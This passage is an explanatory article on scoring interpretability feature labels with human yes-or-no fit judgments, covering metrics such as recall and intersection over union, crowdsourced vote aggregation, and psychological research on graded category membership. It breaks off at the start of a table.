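# Graded categories and the yes-or-no judgments that score feature labels

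## How yes-or-no judgments become a score for a feature label

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network passes an image or a piece of text through layers of simple arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. In much of this work, researchers pick out one part of the network that gives a single number per input and ask which inputs make that number large. The part is called a unit, and the number is its activation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" for a single neuron, a weighted combination of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's numbers as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary.

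A feature label is a short text, such as "dogs" or "words of praise", that describes the inputs a unit responds to. A language model often writes the label, and the label may be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats any such description as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In one common test, a human rater sees the label and an input and answers yes or no to whether the input fits. Each answer is called a fit judgment, and researchers combine many fit judgments into a score for the label.

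The test is less straightforward when a label names a category without a sharp boundary, as most everyday words do. A number is either prime or not, but psychologists have known since the 1970s that people disagree about what belongs in ordinary categories such as fish or sports, and that the same person may give a different answer a month later. An item is a borderline case if competent people disagree about it or if one person's answer changes.

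Psychologists distinguish typicality from graded membership, which raters can easily confuse. Typicality is how good an example of its category an item is, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating on a scale. Graded membership is the degree to which the item belongs to the category, from 0 for a clear non-member to 1 for a clear member. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, illustrates the difference with birds. Most English speakers consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, yet almost everyone agrees that both are birds, so both have a membership of 1. Nobody can observe a degree of membership directly, so Hampton uses the share of people who say yes, the item belongs, as an index of it.

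Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated kinds of input. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing its activation alters the model's behaviour for both concepts. Researchers turned from single neurons to sparse autoencoder features in large part because of polysemantic neurons. A rater can be puzzled by a polysemantic unit even when the label is clear, or by a vague label even when the unit responds to only one thing.

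Suppose a unit carries the label "sports", and the test inputs are five short texts, about tennis, hiking, darts, chess and gardening. Most of these activities have been used in experiments. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, gave 250 psychology students in Leuven a list of 24 candidate items for each of eight categories and had them circle 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Under "sports", the students split over hiking, darts, chess and billiards. Tennis is a clearer case. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked sixty students the same kind of question twice, about a month apart, and every student answered the same way on tennis both times. Gardening is included because most people would not call it a sport.

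### From inputs to two lists of numbers

For years, researchers chose formulas for scoring feature labels with little justification. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods from 19 earlier studies, though they look very different, fit a single framework, which they named NeuronEval. Every score in that framework compares two lists of numbers, one from the network and one from the raters.

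The inputs used to test a label should not overlap with those used to write it, since a label fitted to a handful of examples would otherwise get credit for describing those same examples. Choosing inputs from only one part of the feature's activation range also distorts the score, as the formulas below show. The evaluation in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a fairly careful recent example. It uses separate articles for writing labels and for testing them. It tests each label on up to 50 inputs that activate the feature, spread over all four quarters of its activation range, and on 50 random inputs that do not. It also uses up to 50 harder inputs, which leave the feature inactive but activate a similar one.

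Next the researcher runs the network on every input and records the unit's activations in an activation vector, with one entry per input. Many scores need ones and zeros, so the researcher picks a threshold and counts the unit as active above it. A typical rule sets the top 5 per cent of activations to 1 and the rest to 0. The network doesn't determine that percentage, and Oikarinen and colleagues usually tuned it separately for each scoring formula on a small set of held-out units.

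Several raters then judge whether each input fits the label, and the share who say yes becomes that input's entry in a second list, the concept vector. If six out of ten raters say that darts fits "sports", the entry for darts is 0.6. Researchers can also fill the concept vector from a labeled dataset or with a language model's judgments. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, uses a language model as the judge. The judge receives the label with 10 top-activating and 15 random inputs and returns a list of ones and zeros. The prompt asks whether each text activates the unit, which is slightly different from asking whether the text fits the label.

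The last step is to compare the two vectors with a formula, or metric. The number that comes out is the score.

### Recall, precision and intersection over union

Write A for the activation vector after its conversion to ones and zeros, and C for the concept vector after the same treatment. Let |A| be the number of active inputs, |C| the number of inputs that raters judge to fit, and A·C the number of inputs that are both. Three widely used metrics are then:

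- recall = A·C / |A|
- precision = A·C / |C|
- intersection over union = A·C / (|A| + |C| − A·C)

Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label. Precision is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit. Intersection over union is the share of inputs that do both, out of all inputs that activate the unit or fit the label.

The literature uses "recall" and "precision" in two opposite ways. The definitions above treat the label as a predictor of the unit. Other work treats the unit as a detector for the category, which swaps the two terms. For example, a 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues reported as precision the quantity that NeuronEval lists as recall. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary and treat the label as the predictor.

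The paper's worked example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active only on pets, so A is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Four candidate labels produce four different concept vectors. "Dog" fits the first and third images, "cat" the second, "pet" the first three, and "animal" all six.

| Label | Images that fit | Active images that fit (of 3) | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
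|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

"Pet" is the correct label and gets a perfect score on all three metrics, but only intersection over union ranks it above the other labels. Recall does not penalize a label that is too broad, so "animal" also gets a perfect recall score even though half of the animals leave the unit inactive. "Dog" and "cat" each miss some of the images that activate the unit but still get perfect precision, because precision does not penalize a label that is too narrow.

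A label for a polysemantic unit tends to be too narrow. A common model treats such a unit as active when an input belongs to either of two categories, such as "water or river", an example from Oikarinen and colleagues. A label that names only one of the two covers only some of the active inputs, so it may have perfect precision but low recall.

### Why the top inputs measure recall alone

Human studies have mostly shown raters the inputs with the highest activations and asked whether the label describes them. Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the label, so a researcher can calculate it without asking raters about inactive inputs. Precision and intersection over union also require judgments on inactive inputs, because both depend on the number of fitting inputs in the whole set.

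Suppose that the texts on tennis, darts, hiking and chess activate the invented unit and the text on gardening does not. Raters would answer yes to the label "leisure activities" for all four active inputs, giving it a recall of 1. The gardening text would show that the label is too broad, but raters in a study of top inputs would not see that text.

The main advantage of the practice is that it saves money. Most inputs in a large dataset do not contain the category in question, and paying people to say no thousands of times is expensive. It also produces noisy data, because a few mistaken yes votes can outnumber the real instances of a rare category. Lamsiyah and colleagues nonetheless rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. They count correct prediction on unseen positive and negative inputs as moderate evidence and reserve the strongest grade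 for tests with hard negatives and counterexamples.

An easy compromise is to mix top inputs with a few random ones, but these often miss a label's errors. If a label is too broad and wrongly covers 1 per cent of all inputs, a random draw of 15 will include at least one wrongly covered input only about 14 per cent of the time. In the other draws, the label will look faultless. The 15 random inputs in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* would miss such an error about as often. The harder inputs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* address the problem more directly because they come from the region where a broad label is likely to be wrong.

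### Two sanity tests for metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the toy pet example into two tests that apply to any metric. Each test damages a concept vector that suits the unit. In the missing-labels test, each 1 in the vector becomes 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, enough randomly chosen 0s become 1s to double the number of fitting inputs on average, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged vector a lower score in both tests.

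For each metric the researchers recorded the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and again on simulated units that matched a category perfectly. To pass, a metric had to detect the damage more than 90 per cent of the time in every version. A selection of the results on real units shows how far apart the metrics lie:

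| Metric | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
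| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

Five of the 18 metrics passed. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union. Correlation is the Pearson coefficient between the two vectors. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, so adding a constant to every activation badly distorts its results but leaves the other metrics unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over every cut-off for the concept vector.

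Recall never fell in the extra-labels test, as the formula implies, because additional fits can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Random deletion does not change expected precision, so on real units precision fell about half the time. Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample but failed when half of them came from the top of the activation range, so a good metric can still fail because of how the inputs are sampled.

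Rare categories account for most of the failures. Prevalence is the share of all tested inputs that belong to the category the label names, and accuracy is the share on which the two vectors agree. Suppose a unit perfectly matches a category with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. Doubling the number of inputs judged to fit the label lowers accuracy by just 0.001, because the unit is still inactive on nearly all inputs and those inputs still do not fit. Intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Rare categories are normal for sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be active on few inputs.

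Real labels may not go wrong at random. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image model with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the five metrics passed again. In a separate comparison, they used units with known functions, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, and checked how reliably each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.81 for intersection over union and 0.67 for recall. Final-layer units may differ from units deeper inside a network, and the researchers advise against relying too heavily on that ranking.

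Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. They ran the tests only with concept vectors that already consisted of ones and zeros, so an image either had the label "dog" or lacked it. The results are good evidence of how metrics handle labels that are too broad or too narrow, but they provide no evidence of how metrics behave when raters disagree, which matters more for vague labels.

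### What rounding removes

NeuronEval initially records split votes by defining the entry for each input as the share of raters who say yes, the same quantity Hampton uses as an index of graded membership. For recall, precision, intersection over union and several other metrics, it then rounds that share to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

The example below shows the effect on the "sports" unit, using invented activations and votes. Ten raters vote on each input, and an activation of 3 or more counts as active.

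| Input | Activation | Active | Yes votes | Share | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Darts | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hiking | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chess | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gardening | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Four inputs are active and three of them fit the label after rounding, so recall is 0.75, precision is 1, and intersection over union is 0.75. If one rater changes from yes to no on hiking, hiking's share of yes votes drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and its rounded entry changes from 1 to 0. Recall and intersection over union then both fall to 0.5, so changing one vote out of fifty lowers each by a third.

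Even if no votes change, the score depends on how the tie on hiking is treated. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a companion study with paid online raters, defines a majority as strictly more than half. Under that rule, hiking does not fit the label, and the same fifty answers give a recall of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

Rounding erases the difference between tennis, with ten votes, and hiking, with five, but exaggerates the one-vote difference between hiking and chess by putting them on opposite sides. Correlation can use the shares without rounding. In this example it is 0.99 both before and after the rater's change of mind, though it is this high only because the invented activations rise and fall with the votes. Cosine similarity also uses the shares directly, and the area under the precision-recall curve uses their order. Of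 the five metrics that passed the sanity tests, only the F1-score and intersection over union require rounding.

Whether rounding does harm depends on why the raters split. If the four people who accepted chess misread the question or clicked carelessly, the majority is right and rounding removes their mistakes from the score. If chess is something like four-tenths of a sport, 0.4 was the correct entry and rounding it to 0 introduces an error.

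## A split vote as rater error

Some questions put to raters have a right answer that a few of them miss. If two out of nine raters say that a photograph of a lizard doesn't show one, they probably looked too quickly, clicked the wrong box or mistook the lizard for a dead leaf. On this view, every input either fits the label or doesn't, and disagreement among raters is measurement error. The remedy is to collect several judgments and combine them, as with any noisy measurement.

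If each rater errs on 23 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, a majority of three raters is wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine about 3.5 per cent. A researcher can therefore get good answers from mediocre raters by hiring enough of them. Treating a split vote as rater error also gives a score a definite target: the number the formula would produce if every entry in the concept vector were correct. Anyone who rejects this view has to define another target before asking how far off a score is.

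### Choosing which images to show

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied this view to feature labels on a large scale in *Beyond Top Activations*, a revised version of the 2025 study *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* with several changed figures. To find out which automatic methods write the best labels for neurons in image models, they scored each label by the correlation between activations and fit judgments. Correlation requires judgments on inputs across the whole activation range. At the rates they paid, judging all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and label, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million.

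Random sampling is a poor way to reduce that cost when the concept is rare. The estimate is most stable when an image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation, which is its standardised activation times its standardised concept entry. The concept entries are unknown until the raters answer, so the researchers used predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They mixed these guided draws with uniform random draws, in a ratio of four to one, so that images SigLIP had scored wrongly could still be selected. The final calculation weights each image to correct for its chance of selection, so an image ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts for a tenth as much.

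This sampling cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, when SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, correlations estimated from 180 images had an average error of 9 per cent, compared with 68 per cent under uniform sampling. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the two methods had nearly the same error, about 27 per cent.

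### Three ways to combine votes

The researchers compared three ways of combining several votes on an image into one entry. Averaging takes the share of yes votes, majority vote rounds that share to 0 or 1, and the third method uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the image truly fits the label, given the votes.

The calculation needs two numbers. One is the error rate, η, which is the chance that a rater gives the wrong answer. The other is the prior, β, which is the probability that the image fits before anyone has voted. Suppose m raters vote and a of them say yes. If the image fits, those a raters are right and the other m − a are wrong, so the probability of the votes is (1 − η)^a · η^(m − a). If the image does not fit, the probability is η^a · (1 − η)^(m − a). Bayes' rule weights the two cases by their priors:

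P(fits | votes) = β(1 − η)^a η^(m − a) / [β(1 − η)^a η^(m − a) + (1 − β) η^a (1 − η)^(m − a)]

The same result is easier to read as odds, meaning the probability that the image fits divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after voting = β / (1 − β) × ((1 − η) / η)^(yes votes − no votes)

Each yes multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and each no divides them by the same factor. Only the margin matters, so a vote of six to four counts as much as two to zero, and a tie leaves the prior odds unchanged.

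The 2025 version of the study used an error rate of 13 per cent and a prior of 1 per cent, so 100 of every 10,000 images would fit the label. Two raters would both say yes to about 76 of the 100 that fit (0.87 squared is 0.76) and to about 167 of the 9,900 that do not (0.13 squared is 0.017). An image with two yes votes out of two therefore has only a 31 per cent chance of fitting. A third yes raises it to 75 per cent. The revised version uses an error rate of 23 per cent and a prior of 5 per cent, so the probability starts higher but each yes vote raises it less.

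| Votes | Averaging | Majority vote | Bayes, η = 0.13, β = 0.01 | Bayes, η = 0.23, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

When raters vote two to one in favour, majority vote counts the image as a full member, while Bayes' rule with the revised settings gives a 15 per cent chance that it fits.

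The effect on the "sports" unit is just as large. With the revised settings, the entry for darts falls from 0.6 to 0.37, hiking from 0.5 to 0.05, and chess from 0.4 to less than 0.01. The correlation with the invented activations drops from 0.99 to 0.83. A prior of 5 per cent is too low for a list of mostly leisure activities. A prior of one half would return hiking to 0.5, but it would still move darts from 0.6 to 0.92 and chess from 0.4 to 0.08. Like rounding, this adjustment improves the entries only if the split comes from mistakes.

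The researchers also tried two kinds of prior. Their uniform prior gives every image the same starting probability, 5 per cent in the revised study. Any value from 2 to 20 per cent worked about equally well in their tests, probably because changing it mostly rescales the entries, which does not affect a correlation. The other kind starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image, which the human votes then update.

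### The comparison of labelling methods

To test sampling and vote-counting together, the researchers had nine online workers judge each of 600 images for each of ten neurons. They used as ground truth the class labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by class. Combining the votes with Bayes' rule cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together with the better sampling, it reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy about fortyfold, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160 for the full study.

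The full study covered 100 random neurons from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. An automated test with SigLIP had first narrowed eight labelling methods to five. Three raters then judged each of 180 images for every neuron and label, for a total of 540,000 fit judgments. The raters were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each had more than 10,000 approved tasks. In each task, a worker saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept. A task paid five cents and took about one second per image.

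The average correlations for the vision transformer were as follows. All three columns use the same human votes.

| Labelling method | Majority vote | Bayes, uniform prior | Bayes, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| DnD | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

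Linear Explanations ranked first on both networks under every way of counting. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the method being the only one that fits labels to the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA rely on large language models but did no better than the simpler methods, partly because they focus on the highest activations and so produce labels that are too specific. The best average correlation was only about 0.2.

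The rest of the ranking is less secure. MAIA is last under majority vote and third with the SigLIP prior, while DnD drops from third to last. The lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant on both networks with the SigLIP prior, but on neither with the uniform prior (p = 0.43 on the transformer and 0.06 on ResNet-50). The version of Linear Explanations in the study also used SigLIP to write its labels, so a prior from the same family of models may favour it. Scores based only on human opinion are therefore good evidence that Linear Explanations beats MAIA, but not that it beats CLIP-Dissect.

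### Raters with error rates of their own

Assuming a single error rate for everyone simplifies an older statistical model. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered medical records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different responses. They showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

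The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the probable true answers, giving more weight to the raters who now look reliable, and measures the raters again, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. Each rater has a separate error rate for every true category, which distinguishes raters who say yes too easily from those who say no too easily.

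Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the estimate goes against the majority vote. Each item belongs to category 1 or category 2, and only 20 per cent belong to category 1. Two raters choose category 1 for an item and a third chooses category 2. When an item belongs to category 2, the first two raters still choose category 1 40 and 30 per cent of the time. The third rater is more accurate and chooses category 2 for only 10 per cent of the items that belong to category 1. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three votes gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2, so the item has an 89 per cent chance of belonging to category 2.

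If a rater's answers have nothing to do with the item, they cancel out of the model's calculation. A rater who leans strongly towards yes still provides information, because the model discounts the lean. For feature labels, a person with a broad idea of what counts as a sport would show up as a rater with a high rate of false yeses. The model would correct that person's answers as it would a careless worker's, although the person may have made no mistake.

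Passonneau and Carpenter also applied the model to judgments of which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, for 45 English words. They collected judgments from up to 25 online workers per sentence, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words, but the model assigned most sentences a sense with high certainty. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that a question has no answer. However, the model assumes from the start that each sentence has exactly one correct sense, so a high probability for one sense cannot confirm that assumption.

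### Whether there is a true answer to miss

Measuring a rater's error rate requires a set of correct answers. In the crowdsourced study these came from ImageNet, which gives each photograph one class even if several things are in the picture. A rater who correctly spots a second object can therefore be counted as wrong. The researchers acknowledge in the supplement that the ImageNet labels contain errors and ambiguity, and that they chose classes they considered less ambiguous to limit the problem. The 13 per cent in the 2025 version likewise came from neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

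The researchers therefore took the error rate from the cases where a true answer is most plausible and applied it to labels of every kind. In the main study, MAIA labeled one ResNet-50 neuron "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". Two people can look carefully at a photograph of a dull green pond and disagree about whether it fits that label, and no ImageNet class label could show which of them was wrong. MAIA sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", and it is hard to say what would count as a correct yes for that.

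Raters also agreed less in the main study. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.395 in the test with ImageNet classes, but 0.274 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.191 for the transformer labels. Kappa tends to fall when a concept is rare, so vagueness may not be the whole explanation. The researchers blame a mixture of poor work, ambiguity in the task and bad labels.

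### Whether errors fall evenly

The simple Bayes rule also assumes that an error is equally likely on every image, which is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.395. If two raters each err independently on 23 per cent of images, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 65 per cent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at least 50 per cent, so kappa can be at most (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.29. The raters' kappa was higher, so they must have made many of their mistakes on the same images. An imbalance between false yeses and false noes could also raise the maximum, but to about 0.39 at most, and that would require one of the two kinds of mistake never to occur.

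Several raters can make the same mistake on a hard item. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a collection of texts in which several annotators missed the same names because those names were hard to recognise. To account for such shared mistakes, later versions of the Dawid and Skene model include a difficulty parameter for each item.

The supplement reports a similar extension, in which every pair of image and concept has its own error rate. The researchers chose the spread of rates that best matched the workers' votes, a beta distribution with parameters 0.75 and 2.5. The average rate is still 23 per cent, but about a fifth of the pairs have an error rate below 5 per cent, and about an eighth have one above 50 per cent. For pairs above 50 per cent, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60 per cent of raters answer an image wrongly, the majority vote of nine raters will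 be wrong 73 per cent of the time.

The more realistic model estimated correlations slightly less well than the simple one. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that nine votes may be too few to work out an error rate for each image. Assuming an even error rate can therefore work well enough for ranking labelling methods, even though it does not describe how people answer.

### What would count against the view

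Much of the disagreement in the crowdsourced study was error. Three of the researchers rated 150 images for each of the ten test neurons and reached a kappa of 0.774, about twice the workers' figure. If their mistakes were even and independent, that would correspond to an error rate of no more than 6 per cent. The researchers had more reason to take care than workers paid a third of a cent per image, and they knew the concepts because they had picked them. Expertise also matters. Most people cannot tell a ground beetle from other beetles in one second, but an entomologist can settle the question, and laypeople who disagree with the entomologist are wrong.

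Uneven errors alone do not refute the view, because its defenders can say that some images are harder than others. Hiking, with five yes votes out of ten, would then be a very hard item with a hidden right answer. But an item with no right answer would produce the same five votes, and no formula applied to those votes can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires changing the conditions. If the split is due to error, it should shrink when raters have more time, a clearer picture or better training. A split that persists among careful people who know all the relevant facts about hiking would count heavily against the error view.

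Another test is to ask the same people again. A rater should not repeat a careless slip on the same item, so if one rater accepts chess every time and another rejects it every time, inattention cannot explain their disagreement. Psychologists who have repeated their questions found that changed answers were concentrated on items of intermediate membership, whereas pure carelessness would scatter the changes over clear and unclear items alike.

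## A yes as a cut through graded membership

Changed answers may cluster on intermediate items because people answer by comparison. A rater deciding whether darts is a sport compares it with a central idea of what sports are like, and says yes if the resemblance meets the rater's threshold. Tennis meets nearly everyone's threshold and gardening almost nobody's, but darts falls where thresholds differ between people and may shift from one month to the next. A researcher can then use a vote of six to four to estimate roughly how sport-like darts is, without assuming that anyone made a mistake.

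### Better and worse examples

In most earlier work, philosophers and psychologists assumed that a category has a short list of defining features, and that anything with all of them is a full member. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked people to rate how well various items fitted their idea or image of a category. The ratings were reliable and predicted behaviour in other tasks. People process typical items more quickly and find them easier to learn and remember.

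To find out where these differences come from, Rosch and Mervis (*Family Resemblances*, 1975) gave 400 students the names of everyday things and 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. The things came from six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with 20 items in each. The researchers counted how many of a category's 20 items had each attribute, then scored each item by adding up the counts for all its attributes. Items that shared many attributes with many other members scored high, and people also rated these items as typical. The rank correlations between score and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

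Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 items shared, and two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other foods such as bread. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which have a lot in common. A rater deciding whether the label "sports" fits darts probably has no definition to apply, only a good idea of what the clear cases are like.

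### Thirty students and 540 questions

Penguins are poor examples of birds but are definitely birds, so differences in typicality do not show that membership itself is uncertain. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested directly whether membership is uncertain. They used 540 pairs of items and categories, such as apple and fruit, spread over 18 categories. Thirty Princeton students judged whether each item belonged to its category, then judged every pair again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was on a ten-point scale. Because different people gave the ratings and the membership judgments, no one could adjust one to match the other. Ten more students marked pairs in which the item only partly overlapped with the category, and the published item-by-item results leave out every pair that any of them marked.

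The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers when asked again. They disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answers. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, give the example of a parachute from the same data. Its average typicality as a vehicle was 4.38 out of 10. Asked whether it is a vehicle, the students said yes 52 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of them changed their answer between sessions. All of them said that a car is a vehicle and an apartment is not, and none changed their answer about either.

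Verheyen and colleagues report in their 2019 retest study that, across all the questions, 17 per cent of answers went against the majority and 12 per cent changed after a month. In a 2006 replication, the figures were 19 and 10 per cent. Both rates peaked at level 4 of the typicality scale, where 36 per cent of answers went against the majority and 22 per cent changed, and fell quickly towards either end.

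A defender of the error view can reply that the questions in the middle of the scale are harder. This reply works better for items such as the euglena, a single-celled organism on the list of possible animals, than for parachutes or bookends. The students knew what a parachute does and what bookends are for, and no further fact about either would obviously have settled the matter.

### One similarity, two curves

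Hampton gave the fullest statement of the threshold model in 2007. In that model typicality, T, and membership, M, both depend on a single quantity, the similarity S between the item and a person's representation of the category:

T = t(S) and M = m(S)

Typicality rises with similarity to the central case across the whole scale. Membership stays at 0 for dissimilar items, rises through a borderline region, and then stays at 1 however much more similar an item becomes.

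One of Hampton's formulas calculates membership, m, from an item's similarity, S, using a borderline region that runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit H. Membership is 0 below L and 1 above H. In the lower half of the region it is 2 × ((S − L) / (H − L))², and in the upper half it is 1 − 2 × ((H − S) / (H − L))². Suppose that L is 3 and H is 7 on a ten-point scale. An item with a similarity of 4 then has a membership of 0.125, an item at 5 has 0.5, and an item at 6 has 0.875. If a penguin's similarity to the central idea of a bird is 7.5 and a robin's is 9.5, both have a membership of 1, although the robin is clearly more typical.

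Osherson and Smith, two critics of the approach, had concluded from cases like the robin and the penguin that typicality and membership must come from different mental processes. Hampton answers with the example of piano notes. Everyone would call the top two notes "high", so both are full members of the category, yet one is higher than the other. Nobody would infer from this that people use something other than pitch to decide which notes are high. One scale can therefore support both kinds of judgment, though whether it does so for fish or furniture is an empirical question.

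M can rise gradually even if every person answers only yes or no. If each person has a sharp threshold and always says yes above it and no below it, the share of people who accept an item is the share whose thresholds lie below the item's similarity. If thresholds follow a bell curve, this share rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as similarity increases. Hampton also allows for variation in how people picture the item, such as thinking of chess as a world championship or as a game to play with the children, and for some differences in their ideas of the category.

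Hampton thinks people have no fixed boundary in mind because they never learn one. They pick up words mostly by hearing others apply them to clear cases, and borderline cases seldom come up. When one does, a person estimates what other speakers would say, but those speakers are guessing too.

If this is right, the share of yes votes is the proper entry for an input in the concept vector, but its exact value deserves less trust. Hampton concedes that nobody has a theory of measurement that gives equal steps of membership a fixed meaning. He compares this to temperature before the thermometer, when people could tell which of two things was hotter but not by how much. A researcher can be fairly confident that darts, at 0.6, is more of a sport than chess, at 0.4, but much less sure that the gap between them equals the gap between 0.8 and 1. A correlation between votes and activations treats the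 two gaps as equal.

### How well typicality predicts a yes

The threshold model predicts that items one group of people rates as more typical should get more yes votes from another group. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, checked this against the Princeton results. He dropped carpenter's tools, which had only ten items left after overlapping pairs were removed. That left 482 items in 17 categories.

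He made two adjustments before comparing the ratings with the votes. Some lists contained more genuine members than others, and the typicality raters had judged one category at a time, so a rating of 5 did not mean the same thing in every list. Hampton therefore subtracted a constant from each category's ratings, using a single parameter to work out all the constants. He also converted the yes rates to a scale on which an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. On that scale, z is the number of standard deviations above or below the point where half the people say yes. The best-fitting line was:

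z = −2.91 + 0.57 × corrected typicality

Converting z back into percentages gives the predicted votes:

| Corrected typicality | Predicted yes votes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 6 | 69% |
| 8 | 95% |

The students' thresholds averaged a typicality of about 5.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. That is a wide spread on a ten-point scale, but it also includes everything else that makes answers vary.

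Predicted and observed yes rates correlated at 0.927, so typicality ratings alone accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in the votes. Some of this success was easy to achieve because the lists included items such as a car as an animal, which any sensible theory predicts will get low ratings and few votes. Hampton therefore repeated the comparison on the 324 items with between 5 and 95 per cent yes votes. The correlation was still 0.85, which is strong evidence for the model, since these are the items it was designed to explain. More than a quarter of the variation remains unexplained, but part of that must be chance. With only 30 voters, chance alone typically shifts a yes rate near one half by about nine percentage points.

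The fit varied a good deal between categories. Among borderline items, the correlation was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish and animals. Fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 had yes rates from 20 to 90 per cent. Sports, like birds, followed a neat rising curve, so the model should suit the label "sports" better than "fish".

### Whales, tomatoes and orange juice

For 36 items the votes lay more than two standard deviations from the prediction. If the misses had been purely random, about 22 items would have been that far out. Hampton looked through the list and proposed several reasons for the excess:

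| Items | Yes votes, given their typicality | Proposed reason |
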